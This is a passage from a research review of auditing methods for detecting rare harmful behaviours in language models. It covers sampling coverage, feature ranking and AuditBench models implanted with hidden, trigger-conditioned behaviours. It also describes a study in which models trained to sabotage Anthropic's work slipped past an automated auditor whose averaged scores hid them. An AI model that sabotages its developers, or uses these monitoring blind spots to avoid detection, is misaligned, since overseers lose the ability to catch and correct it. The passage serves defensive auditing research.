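No method can group examples that aren't in its data. Suppose a harmful behaviour occurs independently on one token in 100,000. The chance that a sample of n tokens contains it at least once is

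1 − (1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−n/100,000)

For 10,000 tokens, the chance of finding at least one example is 1 − e^(−0.1), or 9.5%. One example is rarely enough, because a single odd token won't form a cluster, so the table also gives the chance of finding 20.

| Tokens sampled | Expected examples | Chance of at least 1 | Chance of at least 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% | Practically 0 |
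| 100,000 | 1 | 63% | Practically 0 |
| 300,000 | 3 | 95% | Practically 0 |
| 1 million | 10 | Over 99.9% | 0.3% |
| 3 million | 30 | Practically 100% | 98% |

Quanta Discovery from Gradients used 10,000 tokens, which would probably have included no example of such a behaviour. It also compares every pair of tokens, so using 3 million tokens would require 90,000 times as many comparisons.

The assumption of independence is also optimistic, because the behaviour may cluster in a few conversations. If it appears ten times in each affected conversation of 1,000 tokens, only one conversation in 1,000 contains it. A sample of ten whole conversations also has 10,000 tokens, but only a 1% chance of including an affected one.

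Even when SAEs train on billions of tokens, they favour features that are common in their data, because training minimises an average error in which every token counts equally. A feature that removes 50 units of error on one token in 100,000 reduces the average error by 0.0005, while a feature that removes only 0.1 units on one token in 100 reduces it by 0.001, twice as much. The atomic theory of Peng, Kleinberg and Garg likewise guarantees that a dictionary of a given size will recover only the more common atoms.

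Targeted sampling makes a rare behaviour more common in the text researchers study. If the behaviour occurs on one token in 1,000 of that text, a sample of 10,000 tokens should contain about ten examples. Researchers have to guess where trouble is likely, for example in conversations about AI policy, but not what form it will take. This may be why varied prompts from a helper model worked so well in AuditBench.

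Sampling from a model can also show what to look for. One AuditBench model gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and behaved normally with everyone else. Ordinary chat rarely revealed this. When an investigator had the model write the user's messages instead of the assistant's, it produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which exposed the condition that triggered the behaviour. The investigator then found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts, depending on how it had been implanted.

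A fixed list of scenarios, by contrast, only changes which behaviours are missed. With the 106 standard scenarios, the investigator found a tendency to agree with mistaken users in 41 of 64 attempts, up from 17, but found a hidden concern for animal welfare in 37, down from 60.

Averaging can hide a behaviour even when an audit has collected enough examples of it. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and asked an auditor to tell them from two harmless ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations per audit from some 700 instructions. On its own, the agent flagged one of the three saboteurs. It had scored individual conversations from the other two correctly, but those models' average scores looked like those of the harmless models. A person who read the highest-scoring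 conversations identified all five models correctly.

An average can hide rare behaviour. If 10 of 2,100 conversations score 9 and the rest score 2, the average is 2.03. Ranking features by their average change has the same problem. A feature that rises by 10 on one prompt in 1,000 and stays the same on the rest has an average change of 0.01, so it ranks below a feature that rises by 0.05 on every prompt. Researchers looking for rare behaviour should therefore rank by extremes as well as by averages.

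**Comparing two versions** of a model can avoid the coverage calculation when an internal change shows up on ordinary prompts. In the emergent misalignment study, the change in the most relevant features on a single prompt was enough to separate misaligned models from aligned ones, and the sample didn't need to contain the bad behaviour. But the comparison would miss a harmful tendency that both versions learned in pre-training, and on ordinary prompts it might miss one that only a rare input triggers.

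### Turning a discovery into a test

Several of the bottom-up studies present their methods as a first step. Cho and colleagues suggest clustering a model's possible continuations of a prompt and then tracing the circuit of a chosen cluster. Patel and colleagues treat attribution graphs as a source of hypotheses, and their search over Wikipedia prompts produced two graphs worth following up. A combined study of a harmful behaviour could go like this:

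1. Describe in words the behaviour that a feature, cluster or graph seems to reflect.
2. Write new prompts on which the description predicts the behaviour, and closely matched ones on which it doesn't.
3. Measure the behaviour from the model's answers, with graders who don't know which features were active.
4. Strengthen and weaken the feature, and do the same with random features for comparison.
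5. Trace a circuit only if the behaviour holds up.

Testing on new prompts matters because discovery involves many comparisons. If researchers use a 5% significance threshold to test 1,000 features that have no real effect, about 50 will pass by chance.

In the AuditBench model that was sceptical about AI regulation, SAE features suggested the subject and the investigator's questions revealed the bias. To turn this finding into a task, researchers could write 100 questions about proposed AI laws and 100 matching questions about laws for other industries, then count how often the model argues against each set of laws. If it opposed 70 of the AI laws and 30 of the others, they would have a measured bias that they could track in later versions. If it opposed 70 of each, they would have to correct their description of the behaviour and study a dislike of regulation in general.

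The last step needs care. Li and Subramani found that circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks are barely specific to their tasks, so removing the circuit for a harmful behaviour might damage useful abilities just as much.

Researchers can also use known problems to look for unknown ones. Dupre la Tour and Mossing started with examples of two known problems and found one feature that contributes to both. Researchers could next measure that feature's activity across a large collection of the model's own answers and read the ones where it is most active, to see whether it contributes to a third problem that nobody has identified yet.
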